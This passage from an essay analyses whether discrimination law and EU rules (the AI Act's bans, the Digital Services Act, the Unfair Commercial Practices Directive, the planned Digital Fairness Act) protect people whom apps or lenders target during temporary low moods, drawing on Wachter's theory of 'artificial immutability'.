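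A fourth test is relevance, or whether a characteristic has anything to do with the decision. Wachter considers this test useless for AI because the purpose of machine learning is to find correlations that people would never have suspected, so almost anything can turn out to be relevant. A low mood, for example, is dangerous because it is highly relevant to a model that predicts impulse purchases.

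However, the test of lasting disadvantage seems to miss harm that builds up over time. People pass through the low-mood group quickly, but the practice of exploiting them can go on for years. A user who is low one evening in five, and spends €2 more each time because of how the app responds, loses €146 a year. A law that requires a disadvantaged group may not apply, because nearly every user loses a similar amount at different times.

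Wachter also doubts that algorithmic groups suffer the same moral wrong. She finds that theories of discrimination share the assumption that the discriminator regards some people as inferior, whereas a company sorting users by clicks usually just wants its system to work better. Her reading of the theories is debatable, because she also reports Richard Arneson's view that residents discriminate wrongfully if they keep Black people out of a neighbourhood only to protect property prices. If discrimination can be wrong when the motive is financial, a profit motive can't excuse the company behind the app.

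### A characteristic that lasts an hour

Wachter nevertheless thinks the law should protect algorithmic groups, for a new reason. She argues that discrimination law helps people plan their lives and get education, work, loans and housing, which they can do only if the criteria for important decisions are stable, transparent, sensibly connected to the decision and ethically acceptable. AI can use criteria that people can't understand or influence, and in practice these are as fixed as an inherited characteristic. She calls this "artificial immutability" and lists five sources of it, some of which fit a mood much better than others.

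| Source | Does it fit a low mood that lasts an hour? |
|---|---|
| Opacity: people lack information about the criteria | Yes. Ana doesn't know that the app has classed her as low. |
| Vagueness: the information they get is too general to act on | Yes, if the app says only that it uses "your activity". |
| Instability: the system's rules change or produce unpredictable results | Yes, if the company keeps retraining the model. A change in Ana's mood is a different matter. |
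| Involuntariness and invisibility: the system uses behaviour that people don't control or notice giving away | Yes, for scrolling speed. Less so for searches. |
| Lack of a social concept: nobody has a word for the group | No, for sadness. Yes, for the mixture of signals that the model actually uses. |

On this count, the theory covers most of what the app does. But "immutability" is an awkward word for a mood that will pass by the end of the day. Ana can't lift her mood at will, but she can close the app and come back tomorrow, whereas waiting a day doesn't help a person whom a bank rejects because of her race. Wachter could answer that closing the app helps only if Ana knows why she should close it.

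The theory applies best when a decision's effects outlast the mood. Wachter reports that lenders can assess creditworthiness partly from how fast an applicant scrolls through a website. Suppose Ana applies for a five-year loan of €10,000 on a bad evening, and her slow scrolling raises the interest rate from 8% to 10%. She pays about €580 more over the five years. Her mood has passed long before the first payment, and she has no way to find out that it affected her rate. This is the kind of harm Wachter describes, because a characteristic Ana can't control has made it harder for her to get something she needs.

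The countdown timer harms Ana differently. It makes the shop's goods easier for her to get than she would want on a better day, so the only thing blocking her plans is her own weakened judgement. Wachter's account of discrimination as a barrier to goods and services therefore doesn't explain why this is bad, though her underlying value still does, since she wants people to have control over their lives.

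Artificial immutability also doesn't separate protective uses of a mood from exploitative ones. An app that hides gambling advertisements when it detects a low mood uses the same opaque, involuntary signals as an app that shows more of those advertisements. Wachter treats whether using a criterion is justified as a separate question from whether people can control it. She proposes that companies should have to justify their inferences in advance by showing that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and that the method is accurate and reliable.

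Many mood detectors would have difficulty meeting the last requirement. The best model in the Korean phone study scored 0.60 at detecting how pleasant people felt, where 0.50 is chance. A strict accuracy standard would rule out protective uses as well as exploitative ones, even though their errors do very different amounts of harm. A false alarm in a protective system may only prevent a cheerful user from seeing one gambling advertisement. It would make sense to require less accuracy from a system that can only withhold content.

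Wachter is also sceptical of transparency, because learning that software tracks your eyes doesn't help you control how they move. Transparency might help more with moods than she thinks. If Ana were told that the app shows more offers to people who scroll slowly at night, she could decide in the morning to keep it off her phone after ten.

### What EU law forbids

The EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since February 2025, and three of the bans matter here. The Commission has explained how it interprets them in guidelines, but these aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although enforcement is fragmented.

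*Manipulation.* Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It protects everybody, including people in a brief mood. The European Commission considers it manipulation if an advertiser secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. It considers it persuasion if a system analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge in order to support them.

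A system can fall under the ban because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data. Deleting the mood field is therefore no defence in itself if the retrained model still detects people's weak moments from their scrolling. But the Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulative behaviour, provided the company has taken suitable precautions.

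The requirement of significant harm limits the ban considerably. Losing €146 a year to impulse purchases probably wouldn't meet it, though gambling debts might. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely from a music platform that infers users' emotions and recommends matching songs while avoiding too many depressive ones. This platform needs the mood reading to know when to limit the depressive songs.

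*Exploiting vulnerabilities.* Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic position, again if they materially distort behaviour and significant harm is at least likely. Ordinary low moods aren't on this list. The European Commission says the article doesn't cover loneliness or grievances, for example, because anybody can experience them, but that the ban on manipulation may cover their exploitation.

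The Act's ban can cover temporary conditions, so the fact that moods may pass doesn't explain why it leaves them out. The Commission accepts that temporary unemployment can count as a specific economic situation, so someone who has been out of work for a month may be protected when someone who has been lonely for ten years is not. A lasting depression might count as a disability, which the guidelines describe as a long-term impairment. "Sad teens" can qualify because of their age, whatever their mood, so the Act may protect them even if discrimination law doesn't.

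Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers the inference itself, so regulators don't have to prove that it harmed anyone. It stops a call centre from using voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'. The law makes this distinction because employers and schools have power over people.

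The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, which come from the body or its movements. Typing rhythm counts as biometric data, but the content of a written text doesn't. Scrolling speed resembles typing rhythm, so it might count too. Whether the ban covers an inference doesn't depend on how much the data reveal. A search for "how to get over a breakup" is probably better evidence of somebody's mood than the rhythm in which she typed it.

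The ban also stops some helpful uses. Hasan and Bunescu describe research in which software adapted lessons to students' boredom or engagement and improved their learning. Except for medical or safety reasons, a school in the EU couldn't use such software if it detected boredom from faces or typing. Outside work and education, the AI Act classes emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk instead of banning it.

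### Advertising, consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses especially sensitive data, such as data about their health, religion or ethnic origin. Moods aren't on the list of sensitive data. An inference that a user has depression might count as health data, but an inference that she feels low tonight probably wouldn't. The rule also covers only advertisements that somebody pays the platform to show, so it wouldn't normally apply to the app's offers for its own products.

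Article 28 goes further for children. A platform may not show them advertisements based on profiling with their personal data if it is reasonably certain that they are minors. This bans targeting teenagers by mood, along with every other kind of ad targeting based on profiling. But it might not stop an advertiser from buying ad slots on Sunday evenings based on aggregated figures, because that requires no profile of anyone. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't use profiling. Users who choose it get something close to unawareness, although it can still show everyone gloomy content.

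The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 may be the closest fit for the shopping app. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make consumers take decisions they otherwise wouldn't. The European Commission points out that consumer law, unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, doesn't require significant harm. The directive also bans false claims that an offer is about to expire, so a fake countdown timer is illegal whatever mood the customer is in.

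When judging whether a practice is aggressive, authorities must consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune or circumstance that the trader *knew about* and that was serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. An evening of ordinary low mood may not be serious enough, but a bereavement could be. A company that withholds moods from its systems could then argue that it didn't know about the bereavement, which would help its defence even if its model still responded to the bereavement through proxies.

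| Rule | What it forbids | Does an ordinary low evening count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | An effect, when certain techniques cause it | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, vulnerabilities | An effect on listed groups | Not by itself |
| AI Act, emotion recognition | An inference from biometric data | Only at work or in education |
| Digital Services Act, sensitive data | An input to paid advertising | Probably not |
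| Digital Services Act, minors | Personal data as an input to paid advertising | Yes, for minors |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | An effect on consumers' decisions | Possibly |

Rules about inputs are easier to enforce than rules about effects, because a regulator can check which data a system uses. To apply a rule about effects, the regulator needs evidence that a practice changes people's decisions or is likely to. But rules about effects can cover a model that exploits people even though it isn't given their moods, and they allow a music app to use mood in ways that help people.

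The Commission has been preparing another law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with manipulative and addictive design and with personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The Commission's work programme for 2026 scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so for now the Act gives users no protection. If the Digital Fairness Act defines vulnerability by membership of a group, it will leave out passing moods, as the AI Act's second ban does. A definition based on a person's circumstances at the time of a decision could cover them.
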